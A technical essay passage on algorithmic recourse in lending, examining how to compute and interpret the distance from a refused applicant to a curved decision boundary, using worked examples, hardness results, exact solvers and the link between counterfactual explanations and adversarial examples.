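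But some people who are refused are already qualified. The model may classify a skilled programmer as unskilled because their GitHub profile is empty, and the improvement method could then recommend a university degree when they only need to add code to the profile. The added code would make the profile reflect their actual skill.

A lender can instead change the model, so that the easiest way to get accepted is also a way to become a better borrower. Avasarala and colleagues choose a linear model's weights to account for how people are likely to respond. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error compared with ordinary training, and the reduction was larger when people responded more strongly. Their main experiments don't measure how many people would game the model, and the method assumes that the lender knows the causal graph. Giving less weight to features that people can game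 may also reduce accuracy, since these features are sometimes among the best predictors.

### Doing without a causal model

All of these methods need causal knowledge that lenders seldom have. *Algorithmic Recourse* calls reliance on the true causal model its main limitation, and König and colleagues add that it is hard to test whether some unrecorded factor affects several features at once. According to *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, more powerful causal tools fit fewer situations because they need stronger assumptions.

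Wachter and colleagues left causes out because they wanted explanations that "do not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world". The statement that an income of 40 and a debt of 10 would have earned acceptance is about the model, so the lender can check it by running the model. It stays true whether raises tend to reduce people's debts or increase them. Wachter and colleagues also thought that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might eventually help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

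This is a good defence of the explanation, but it doesn't justify using the distance to measure effort. *Algorithmic Recourse* points out that recourse methods without a causal model still make causal assumptions. They assume either that features don't affect each other or that people can change one feature and keep the others fixed without extra effort. For income and debt, both assumptions are doubtful.

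A lender without a causal model can promise to accept anyone who reaches a certain record, as long as it keeps the same scoring model, but it can't promise that a $10,000 raise will produce that record. The applicant may be better able to predict the raise's effect, because they know whether they would use the money to pay off debt or buy a car. If the scoring model is linear, the lender can tell them how much each feature counts and let them work out the effect of their own plans.

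## Computing the distance to a curved boundary

Premise 5 is that we can find the nearest accepted point and that a real person could be there. For a linear model, the distance formula is enough to find the point. In a non-linear model, the effect of a change depends on the starting point, so the best direction from the applicant's record may not be the best one halfway to the boundary.

If the boundary is smooth, the nearest point x* has to meet two conditions. The score there equals the threshold, and the line from the person to x* meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise a small slide along the boundary would shorten the line. With a threshold of 0, this gives

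f(x*) = 0 and x* − x = t·∇f(x*)

Here ∇f is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. In a linear model the gradient is w everywhere, and the equations reduce to the earlier formula. On a curved boundary the gradient depends on x*, which is unknown. Several points may meet both conditions, and some can be much farther away than the nearest. Even a model with one feature may have no closed formula for the distance, because the zeros of a polynomial of degree five or higher cannot in general be written using roots and powers. Gupta and colleagues call a closed formula for a non-linear boundary "either hard or infeasible in general".

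### Which models are hard

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how the computation needed to find the smallest change grows with the size of the model. They considered only yes-or-no features, measured distance by the number of features changed, and asked whether changing at most k features could reverse a given decision.

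The distance is easy to compute for linear models and decision trees. For a linear model, we work out how much each possible change would add to the score, then make the most helpful changes first until the decision flips. For a decision tree, we count the answers on each path to acceptance that differ from the person's own, and the smallest count is the distance. A tree with 1,000 endings needs at most 1,000 counts. Barceló and colleagues prove that a fast method also exists for free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge again.

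For neural networks whose units output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise, deciding whether a change within a given distance reverses the decision has been proved NP-complete. A proposed change can be checked quickly by running the model on it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, an unproved conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The difficulty can be seen in the number of ways the units can be on or off. For any fixed on-off pattern, the network is linear and the distance formula for a linear boundary applies, but 20 units have about a million patterns and 96 units have about 8 × 10²⁸.

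*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the results for other models. Finding the nearest counterfactual can become hard when easy models are combined, and is NP-hard for ensembles of trees and even for ensembles of linear models. The difficulty can also depend on the norm. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which decides a case by looking at the most similar past cases, finding the nearest counterfactual with continuous features is easy under L2 but NP-complete under L1. Requiring the new record to be realistic can make the problem NP-complete even for a linear model, if a neural network judges what is realistic.

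Even an approximate distance, which might be good enough, can be hard to guarantee. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and co-authors on L1 distance in networks with n units. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the true distance, which is a factor of about 7 for 1,000 units.

Artelt and colleagues add three theorems of their own. They concern the objective that Wachter and colleagues made popular, which combines a penalty for missing the desired output with the cost of the change:

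minimise (h(x′) − target)² + λ × cost

Here h is the model's numerical output and λ sets the weight of the cost. The theorems assume that P ≠ NP, that all inputs are yes-or-no, and that the largest possible cost grows no faster than some polynomial in n, the size of the model. Then, for any polynomial p(n), no fast algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, or even a value at most a trillion times too high. This is true for networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models.

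The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a neural network. Each clause of the puzzle is a condition such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and the network has a hidden unit for each clause that outputs a very large number when the clause fails. The total output is 0 only if the input satisfies every clause. The penalty for missing 0 is so large that any answer within the permitted approximation factor must be a solution, so a fast approximation algorithm would solve every such puzzle.

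In this proof, it is already hard to find *any* input with the desired output, let alone the nearest. A lender usually has such inputs on file, in the records of people the model accepts, and a refused person's new record could copy one of them. The theorems are more worrying when the action set rules out most of those records. All these results also concern the worst case, and real credit models may be easier than models built to encode puzzles. Artelt and colleagues describe the question as largely unexplored for continuous features such as income.

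They suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the closest one. That is sensible for advice, since an applicant can still use a recommendation that involves slightly more change than necessary. It is less helpful for measurement, because if the calculated distance is exact for one person and three times too long for another, it can rank their efforts in the wrong order.

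### One step along the slope

The simplest estimate treats the model as linear near the person. For a small change a,

f(x + a) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·a

Setting the right-hand side to zero and repeating the argument for a flat boundary gives

estimated distance = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

Dividing the size of the score by the size of the gradient gives the exact distance if the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. Otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low. In a model with one feature and the score x² − 4, a person at x = 0.5 has a score of −3.75 and a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 3.75. The boundary is at x = 2, so the true distance is 1.5. The estimate is too high because the gradient grows on the way to the boundary. If the score is log x instead, a person at x = 0.1 has a score of −2.30 and a gradient of 10, so the estimate is 0.23. The boundary is at x = 1, so the true distance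 is 0.9. This estimate is too low because the gradient shrinks as x increases.

The estimate is infinite or undefined where the gradient is zero, so it cannot be used for tree ensembles, whose score is flat except for sudden jumps.

The estimated distance also depends on whether it is calculated from the model's scores or its predicted probabilities. Suppose the loan formula came from a logistic regression. The applicant with a score of −0.5 is 4.47 from the boundary. Using scores gives exactly this distance, while using probabilities, with a threshold of 0.5, gives 4.66. For an applicant with a score of −4, the true distance is 35.8, but the estimate from probabilities is 244 because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. The boundary is straight in this case, so the error comes entirely from using probabilities.

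### Repeating the step

The estimate improves if we take the step, recalculate the gradient at the new point, and step again. DeepFool, an algorithm designed to find small changes that fool image classifiers, works this way and stops once the decision changes. For log x, starting at 0.1, the steps lead to 0.33, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.999, covering a distance of 0.899 compared with the true 0.9. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool adds a small extra push.

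For x² − 4, the algorithm does no better than the single step. Its first step goes from 0.5 to 4.25, which is already across the boundary, so it stops with a distance of 3.75. Searching back along the line between the two points would find the crossing at 2. With several features, though, the crossing on that line need not be the nearest point on the boundary, and a first step in a poor direction can lead to a distant part of the boundary.

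The distance to any point the model accepts is at least as long as the shortest distance to the boundary. Repeating the step until the decision changes therefore gives an estimate that may be too high but not too low, whereas a single step can err in either direction.

### The gap between two outputs

A network that sorts people into two classes often produces two raw numbers, called logits, and chooses the class with the larger one. Sharma and Paydarfar (2020), in *FaiR-N*, use the gap between the logits as the distance:

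d̂(x) = |g₀(x) − g₁(x)|

They aim to control distances while training a network. The slope formula contains a gradient, so training with it requires second derivatives, which take longer to compute. In their experiments, training a two-layer network took about 324 seconds with the logit gap and 472 with the slope formula.

However, the logit gap is a score that depends on the scale the network has learned, so it can be far below or far above the true distance. If the loan formula were a network with logits of 0 for refusal and −0.5 for acceptance, the gap would be 0.5 for an applicant whose true distance is 4.47. As with the loan formula, multiplying both logits by ten would not move the boundary, but the gap would become 5.

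Sharma and Paydarfar defend the gap with a theorem that it has a monotonic relation to the slope estimate, meaning that when one rises, so does the other. Their formula, slightly rearranged, is

d(x) = sinh(d̂(x)) / ‖∇d̂(x)‖

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/2. The formula is correct, and sinh does rise with d̂. But the gradient in the denominator can differ between people. Suppose one person has a gap of 1 and a gradient of length 0.2, while another has a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 1. The slope estimates are 5.88 and 3.63. The person with the smaller gap is farther away, so the relation is monotonic only among people whose gradients have the same length.

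Also, d is the slope estimate calculated from probabilities, not the true distance, so it has the error that turned 35.8 into 244. A corollary in the same paper wrongly states that the gap and the distance are approximately equal close to the boundary. The rescaled logits are a counterexample, because they multiply the gap by ten even there without changing the distance. The proof in effect assumes that the gap's gradient has a length of 1 near the boundary, which need not be true.

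Sharma and Paydarfar checked their trained networks with a separate genetic search in feature space, and the difference between men's and women's average distances was smaller by that measure too. This supports using the logit gap to train those networks on group averages, but it is much weaker evidence that the gap reflects any one person's distance.

### Distance in a lifted space

A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between two classes. It can draw curved boundaries by first computing new features from the old ones and then drawing a flat boundary in the larger, "lifted" space. A function called a kernel makes this practical, because it gives the dot product of two lifted records without listing their features. Gupta and colleagues measure recourse in the lifted space, where the formula for a flat boundary applies:

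r(x) = (w·Φ(x) + b) / ‖w‖

Φ(x) is the lifted record, calculated after their scaling for difficulty.

The distance in the kernel's lifted space is exact, but the nearest boundary point there may not correspond to any possible record. For example, a common degree-two kernel maps a single feature x to x², √2·x and the constant 1. The score x² − 4 is linear in these, with a weight of 1 on x². For a person at x = 0.5, the lifted distance to the boundary is 3.75. The nearest lifted boundary point has x² = 4, but its second coordinate still corresponds to x = 0.5, and no record can have both values. The person actually needs to move 1.5, to x = 2.

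The Gaussian kernel has a different problem. It is defined as

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a width that the modeller chooses. Every lifted record has length 1, and the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2K(x, x′). Since K is never negative, no two people can be more than √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. With σ = 10, in thousands of dollars, a difference of $10,000 becomes a lifted distance of 0.89, and $20,000 becomes 1.32. Differences of $50,000 and $500,000 both come to 1.41, so two applicants with very different amounts to earn can look equally far from acceptance.

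The lifted distance is still useful as a lower limit. If it is r for a Gaussian kernel, every accepted record must be at least r away in the lifted space, and reversing the formula gives

true L2 distance ≥ σ·√(−2 ln(1 − r²/2))

When r is 0.3 and σ is 10, no accepted record can be closer than about $3,030. The nearest one might be much farther.

While fitting the classifier, Gupta and colleagues multiply this distance by ‖w‖, which leaves the raw score. Their method therefore balances the two groups' average scores in units of the margin, and it converts them to distances only at the end. (The formula they print for ‖w‖ at that stage actually gives its square.)

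### A straight line fitted nearby

When Gupta and colleagues cannot see inside a model, they use LIME, a technique for explaining single predictions. They draw artificial records from a normal distribution centered on the average person in the data and run the model on each one. For each real person, they then fit a linear model to those decisions, giving more weight to artificial records close to that person and keeping only the ten most important features. They use the person's distance to the linear model's boundary to estimate the distance to the real one, and average the results over several sets of artificial records.

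The answer depends heavily on where those records fall. Suppose a lender simply accepts anyone with an income of at least 35, and the applicant earns 30. The true distance is 5. Fit a straight line to the decisions, coded as 0 and 1, for five equally weighted artificial incomes centred on 30, and see where it reaches 0.5:

| Artificial incomes | Decisions | Estimated distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
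| 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 | all refused | none, because the line is flat |
| 22, 26, 30, 34, 38 | only 38 accepted | 6 |
| 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 35 and 40 accepted | 1.67 |

A small increase in spacing changes the estimate from too high to much too low. Real applications use many more records, which smooths out such jumps, but the analyst must still choose how widely to sample. Records that are too close together miss the boundary, while spreading them too widely fits the estimate to parts of the boundary that are irrelevant to this applicant. Sampling around the average person makes this worse for unusual people, who may have few artificial records near them.

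### Searching for an accepted point

Other methods look for an actual record that the model accepts. Gradient search, as in Wachter and colleagues' method, starts at or near the person's record and takes many small steps that reduce the combined objective. It can stop before reaching an accepted record. For example, if the score rises as income goes from 30 to 33, dips, and passes the threshold only at 36, a search that only takes steps that raise the score may stop at 33. Restarting from several points helps but doesn't guarantee success.

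Genetic search keeps a population of candidate records, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. It needs no gradient, so it also works for trees. Growing Spheres samples random records at increasing distances from the person until the model accepts one. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) describes a newer approach in which a large language model proposes changes and the lender's model checks them. It is designed mainly to find many distinct options with a limited number of calls to the language model. An applicant might well prefer such a list, but it may not include the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

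Any error in these methods is an overestimate of the distance, as long as they check that the model accepts the record they find and that the action set permits it. A failed search does not prove that no such record exists.

The size of the error varies widely. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 recourse methods in one framework, with the same datasets and models. Each test used up to 50 people whom the model refused. The table gives results for some of the methods on a credit dataset, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The neural network has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units.

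| Method | Linear model: success | Average L2 | Neural network: success | Average L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter's gradient search | 100% | 0.128 | 70% | 0.165 |
| EMC-COLS | 100% | 0.254 | 100% | 0.521 |
| DiCE | 100% | 0.712 | 100% | 1.083 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 1.496 | 100% | 1.797 |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 2.118 | 100% | 2.110 |

On the linear model, C-CHVAE's average distance is more than 16 times that of the gradient search, though both found an accepted record for everyone. The excess is partly by design, since C-CHVAE looks for records that resemble real data and DiCE looks for varied options. But an auditor who took either method's output as the distance to the boundary would greatly overstate the effort needed to reverse a decision.

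The gradient search succeeded for everyone on the linear model in under a second in total, but on the network, whose boundary is curved, it took 38 seconds and failed for 30% of people. DiCE, which can also keep immutable features fixed, succeeded for everyone on the same network, so the gradient search probably failed because of its search method and not because those people lacked recourse. Its average of 0.165 is also hard to interpret. The benchmark appears to average only over successes, since a method that failed for everyone has no average. If a method fails on the people farthest from the boundary, failing more often makes its average look better.

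Ahmed and colleagues used settings from the original papers or code where they could and did not tune every method, so better settings might narrow some of these differences. They see the distances in their benchmark as proxies for how usable the recommendations are, and recommend testing with people.

### Exact solvers

A solver can avoid this error by proving that no closer point exists. One such method, MACE, by Karimi and colleagues, translates the model into logic. For example, the earlier decision tree becomes "either income is at least 35 and debt is at most 12, or income is below 35 and debt is below 4". A unit in a neural network becomes "either the output equals the sum and the sum is at least zero, or the output is zero and the sum is negative".

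MACE then asks a solver whether any record satisfies the statement and is within a given distance. For the applicant at (30, 10), with L1 distance and an upper limit of 16, the search could go like this:

1. Is there an accepted record within 8? Yes.
2. Within 4? No, and the solver has proved it.
3. Within 6? Yes.
4. Within 5? Yes, because an income of 35 is enough.
5. Within 4.5? No.

The true distance must now be more than 4.5 and at most 5. Each question halves the remaining range, so if distances run from 0 to 1, 10 questions narrow the range to less than 0.001 and 17 narrow it to less than 0.00001.

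Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 refused people for each combination of model and dataset. Their neural networks were small, with two hidden layers of ten units. One rival method picks the closest person in the data whom the model accepts. For random forests and L1 distance, the distances MACE found were on average 82% shorter than the rival's on income data, 97% shorter on credit data and 6% shorter on criminal-justice data. The distance to the nearest accepted person can therefore be a reasonable estimate of the distance to the boundary in one dataset and many times too large in another.

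The average reduction also depended on the precision at which MACE stopped. On the credit data, it was 61% at a precision of 0.001 and 97% at 0.00001. Many of the true distances must have been so short that an error of 0.001 was large by comparison.

The same logic can easily include action sets as extra conditions. In the income data, 20.4% of the nearest counterfactuals for a random forest under L1 distance required a change in age. When Karimi and colleagues ruled out such changes, the distance for those people roughly doubled on average.

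The cut-offs in a tree ensemble divide the possible records into boxes, and every record in a box gets the same decision. A solver therefore only needs to find the nearest box that the model accepts. The example tree has cut-offs at 35 for income and at 4 and 12 for debt, which gives six boxes. With ten features and 50 cut-offs for each, there are about 10¹⁷ boxes, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

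Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, do this with an integer programme. Earlier programmes used a separate yes-or-no variable for every ending of every tree. Parmentier and Vidal use one for each level of a tree, recording whether the person's path turns left or right there. A full tree with five levels of questions has 32 endings but needs only five such variables. Further constraints ensure that a single record could follow all the chosen paths, so the path through one tree cannot require an income above 40 while the path through another requires one below 35. They report optimal answers within a few seconds for datasets with over 50 features and ensembles of hundreds of trees.

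Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared several kinds of exact solver on ten datasets, the largest with 57 features. Their constraint-programming method performed best overall. It numbers the intervals between a feature's cut-offs, stores only the number of the interval containing the feature's value, and removes intervals that cannot be part of a solution. Another type of logic solver did particularly well on forests in which each tree casts a single vote. Parmentier and Vidal's approach remained competitive when a lender could set up the programme once and reuse it for many applicants.

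Khouna and colleagues also explain that errors in approximate methods can make recommendations unfair. These methods regularly produce changes more than ten times as large as necessary. Because the excess can vary from person to person, one applicant may get a nearly minimal recommendation while another gets a needlessly burdensome one.

So the first part of premise 5 is realistic for many tree ensembles, including the gradient-boosted models that lenders often use. For neural networks, whether it is realistic depends on the network's size. Ahmed and colleagues warn that the running time of solver-based methods often grows exponentially with deep models. The tabular foundation models that predicted loan defaults best in Baesens and colleagues' comparison are far larger than MACE's network of 20 hidden units.

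### Proving that there is no way across

An exact solver can prove that someone has no recourse by finding that no permitted record satisfies the model's conditions at any distance.

The lists of reachable records that Kothari and colleagues used to check advice in the FICO data provide another way to prove that a person has no recourse, and it works for any type of model. A person has no recourse if the model refuses every record on their list. For the lender that looks at ten yes-or-no facts, an applicant who can change any of them except an old bankruptcy has 2⁹ = 512 possible records. A computer can check them in moments, even if the model is a huge network, and the lender doesn't need to reveal how the model works. The list depends only on the person and the constraints, so an auditor can reuse it when the lender replaces its model.

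The list of reachable records can be very long. Twenty changeable yes-or-no facts give about a million records, and 40 give about a trillion. A continuous feature such as income has too many possible values to list, although for a tree ensemble it is enough to include one reachable value from each interval between the trees' split thresholds. If the model accepts any record on a partial list, the person has recourse, but if it rejects them all, an acceptable record may still exist outside the list.

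An estimate based on the slope can give a finite distance even when there is no boundary to reach. A model with the score −1 − x² and a threshold of 0 refuses everyone, because the score is below 0 for every value of x. Yet for a person at x = 1, the score is −2 and the gradient has length 2, so the formula gives a distance of 2/2 = 1.

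## What the nearest point across a curved boundary is worth

Premise 5 also requires that a real person could be at the nearest accepted point. Even if a solver found the exact nearest point for every refused applicant, some of those points would be of little use, because the model accepts them by mistake or because nobody has a record like that. A point that is realistic and correctly accepted can still be hard to reach if the applicant's score falls on the way there.

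### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, mentions a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle. He also imagines a loan applicant who gets accepted by claiming to have two more pets than she does. Her circumstances haven't changed, and the bank probably won't ask for proof.

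An attacker typically looks for the smallest change that alters the model's output, which is also the definition of the nearest counterfactual. DeepFool, the repeated-step method described earlier, comes from research on attacks, and Wachter and colleagues call its result "a counterfactual by a different name".

Image classifiers are especially easy to fool. According to one disputed explanation that Freiesleben reviews, many models are close to linear, so tiny changes in many features add up. For a flat boundary, the L-infinity distance is the shortfall divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. If a model uses 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, a shortfall of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 / 7.84 = 0.064. With two such features, the distance would be 25. The L1 distance is 50 in both cases. The L-infinity distance can therefore shrink just because the model uses more features,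 although a person would have to change hundreds of things at once.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare Wachter's method with DeepFool mathematically. They assume that the score is linear near the person, f(x) = w·x + b, and write Wachter's objective as

minimise (f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change, s is the target score and λ is the weight on distance. If m = s − f(x) is the shortfall, setting the derivative to zero gives

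(w·δ − m)·w + λδ = 0

The change δ must therefore be a multiple of w, and solving for the multiple gives

δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

This is a simpler form of the paper's first lemma. DeepFool's step is −f(x)·w / ‖w‖². With a target score of 0, m equals −f(x), so the two steps differ only by the λ in the denominator and become identical as λ goes to zero.

For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, m is 0.5 and ‖w‖² is 0.0125. If λ is also 0.0125, Wachter's method goes only halfway to the boundary, with 1 more income and 2 less debt. If λ is a tenth of that, the change is 1.82 more income and 3.64 less debt. At zero, it is 2 more income and 4 less debt, which reaches the exact nearest point. Wachter and colleagues put the weight on the prediction instead of the distance and raise it until the result is close enough to the target, which has the same effect as lowering λ.

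The two methods coincide only in the limit as λ goes to zero. The paper mistakenly gives the value as λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), because its proof drops a factor of 1/λ when inverting a matrix. For the loan formula, this value is about −0.013. A negative λ rewards distance, so the objective would have no minimum.

The researchers also compared the methods on real data about incomes, criminal defendants and credit applicants, treating every feature as changeable. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then measured how well the methods' rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives average correlations for neural networks on two of the datasets. C&W is another attack that uses gradients. C-CHVAE is the recourse method mentioned earlier that looks for realistic records, and NAE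 is an attack that does the same.

| Recourse method and attack | Income data | Defendant data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Wachter and C&W | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Wachter and NAE | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| C-CHVAE and NAE | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In these tests, Wachter's method agreed more closely with DeepFool, an adversarial attack, than C-CHVAE did. The two methods in the last row agreed almost perfectly, partly because Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues gave them the same networks for generating records, and partly because the methods' objectives are identical when no feature is fixed.

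Despite the resemblance, DeepFool's step for the loan applicant, a small raise and a repayment, is sensible. But the search can't distinguish a sensible change from one that merely tricks the model. Tabei (2026) still describes methods that minimise distance as vulnerable to an "adversarial trap", in which they exploit a model's quirks instead of finding meaningful changes.

### Telling recourse from a trick

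Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are still different kinds of thing. A model must misclassify an adversarial example, or an attacker would have no use for it, whereas a counterfactual only has to get a different decision, right or wrong. An image classifier that never made a mistake would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For a handwritten 3, we could still find the most similar image that it classifies as a 9, but that image would really show a 9.

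He adds, as a smaller difference, that an attack still works if the change is slightly larger than necessary, whereas an explanation may then mislead. For example, if the nearest accepted record differs from the applicant's only in having a higher income, a slightly farther one that also differs in gender would wrongly suggest that gender mattered.

On this view, we can check advice by asking whether acceptance would be the right decision for someone who had followed it. People can usually judge the correct label for an image by looking at it, but the right decision on a loan depends on whether the person would repay, which nobody knows yet. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label. Someone who only just reaches a predicted probability of 0.5 has about an even chance of repaying, so whether the model had misclassified them would be largely a matter of luck.

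Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, make the idea testable by supposing that a panel of experts can overrule the model. They define non-adversarial recourse as a nearby change that reverses the model's decision and that the experts would also accept. Unlike Freiesleben, they don't require the change to be the nearest one.

The experiments covered three recourse methods and three attacks on four datasets about law students, credit and crime. The expert panel was simulated by a vote among the five most similar past cases, using only some of the features. If the simulated experts still refused someone, that person made the change 10% larger in the same direction and tried again, up to five times. By the fifth retry, the change was 61% larger than the original advice.

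Two of the attacks, C&W and DeepFool, were often better than Wachter's method at finding changes the experts accepted. DiCE, one of the recourse methods, and PGD, the third attack, usually gave the best results. The attacks generally made larger changes, which probably helped. A method that stops as soon as it crosses the model's boundary leaves no margin for disagreement between the model and the experts, so the shortest distance probably understates how much a person would have to change to convince a human reviewer.

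Freiesleben had left open whether a better distance would produce fewer adversarial examples. In Leemann and colleagues' experiments, reweighting the features made little difference, and the model mattered more. When they flipped a quarter of the labels in the training data for logistic regressions, accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but the recourse became more adversarial. Training neural networks to resist attacks helped a lot on the law-school data and less on other data. These results all depend on the simulated panel, and real loan officers may disagree with a model in different ways.

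### Accepted regions with nobody in them

A model has to give a decision for every possible record, including records unlike any in its training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that doesn't cross the decision boundary connects it to a real training example that the model correctly puts in the same class. An unjustified counterfactual is in an isolated pocket that contains no such example. The model's decision there may be a by-product of how it fills gaps in the data.

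To look for pockets, they drew a ball around each test case, reaching as far as the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They filled the ball with random points and checked which points in the other class they could link to a real example by a chain of short steps. The table gives four of their five results. The random forests had 200 trees.

| Data and model | Cases with unjustified points nearby | Average share of unjustified points |
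| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| House prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| House prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The danger in practice may be smaller than you would expect from the 81%. Laugel and colleagues also ran three search methods on the cases where more than about a quarter of the nearby points were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the points the methods returned were justified. The lowest figure, 63%, came from a small dataset about flowers. But none of the three methods is guaranteed to find the nearest point. An exact solver will return a point in a pocket whenever that point is the nearest, however small the pocket is.

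Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because everything on one side of a flat boundary is connected. But the nearest point across the boundary can still be a record that nobody has. In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) generated 10,000 artificial records in three clusters and used a model that accepts any record whose second feature is above 6. For people in the lower right cluster, the shortest way across is to raise only the second feature, which leads into a corner that contains no data. A path connects that corner to a real accepted record, but it is long and most of it contains no data either.

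Wachter and colleagues had seen the same problem with grades. Their plain L2 search gave one student the counterfactual grade average of 8.4 mentioned earlier, and another an average of −1.6. They concluded that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close.

### What realism adds to the distance

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, want both the destination and the way there to be realistic. Their example is a low-skilled mortgage applicant who hears that they should double their salary, which may be hard to do without first gaining skills. The FACE algorithm treats each person in the data as a stop and connects people whose records are close together. Each connection has a length of

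−log(density at the midpoint) × distance between the two records

where the density is high if many people have similar records. A standard route-finding algorithm then picks the shortest route to a person whom the model accepts with enough confidence.

Suppose one accepted person is 5 away, across a region with a density of 0.01. The weighted length of that route is 5 × 4.61 = 23.0. Another accepted person is 15 away by short steps through regions with a density of 0.5, and the weighted length of that route is 15 × 0.69 = 10.4. FACE recommends the second person, although the route is three times as long in ordinary distance.

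Because FACE ends at a real person's record, the point it returns is never closer than the nearest accepted person in the data. Karimi and colleagues' results for random forests suggest that requiring a real record can add almost nothing to the distance or multiply it many times, depending on the data. Any detour on the way to that record adds further distance.

A chain of real records doesn't show that anyone has moved along it. The records might belong to a cleaner who earns $30,000, a driver who earns $33,000 and a nurse who earns $36,000, but they don't show how a cleaner becomes a nurse. *FACE* reports tests only on artificial points and images of handwritten digits, where one path led from a 0 to an 8. A follow-up paper, *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), describes the link between such paths and actionability as a hypothesis.

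FACE is also hard to run on large datasets. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, a common implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of people. For 150,000 borrowers, that means a table of 22.5 billion entries, so the paper's experiments used only a sample of the data.

Generative models offer another way to keep the answer realistic. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci introduced C-CHVAE, which uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses a record into a few numbers, and its decoder network builds a record from such numbers. The decoder has learned from real records, so the ones it builds tend to look real. C-CHVAE compresses the applicant's record, tries random points at increasing distances from the compressed version, and decodes each one until the decision model accepts the result. The search takes into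 account features that can't change, such as age, so the advice should suit someone of the applicant's age.

On a credit dataset, C-CHVAE recommended outlier records less often than the other methods, by up to 20 percentage points on one measure. But its recommendations required larger percentile shifts, which is consistent with its long distances in *Recourse Bench*.

Some of that extra distance may be avoidable. C-CHVAE minimises the distance between compressed records, but two records that are close in compressed form can still differ by a large dollar amount. *TABCF* (2024) penalises distance between both the compressed and the original records, and in its tests this gave smaller changes to fewer features than penalising only one of the two distances.

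Requiring realistic records makes distance a better guide to whether a change is possible, but how common a record is does not always show how easy it is to reach. An applicant could clear a debt tomorrow with money from an aunt and end up with a very unusual record. Methods that favour typical records may also limit people to what has been usual for others like them. If few people without a degree have high incomes in the lender's data, the method will tend not to suggest a higher income to applicants without a degree, even if they have just received a good job offer.

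### Half the change, too much change and opposite advice

Even if the recommended point is realistic, an applicant may stop short of it or go past it. With a flat boundary, half the recommended change makes up half of the shortfall, and going further does no harm. Neither may hold when the boundary isn't flat. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a tree ensemble that gives the following scores, with income and debt in thousands of dollars. The lender still accepts anyone with a score of 0 or more.

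| | Income under 32 | 32 to under 34 | 34 to under 36 | 36 to under 40 | 40 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt over 8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Debt over 5, up to 8 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Debt 5 or less | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Dips like the one between 32 and 34 can appear if a few past borrowers with those incomes happened to default. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 could be accepted by paying off 5, but the nearest accepted point is an income of 34, which is 4 away under all three norms.

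If the applicant gets a raise of only 2, their score falls from −0.5 to −0.8, but their distance to the boundary falls from 4 to 2. Moving halfway to the nearest accepted point always halves the distance, so partial progress counts in full when measured by distance, even if the score gets worse. To use the other route after this raise, the applicant would still need to pay off 5, whereas under the original formula the same raise would have reduced the repayment from 5 to 4.

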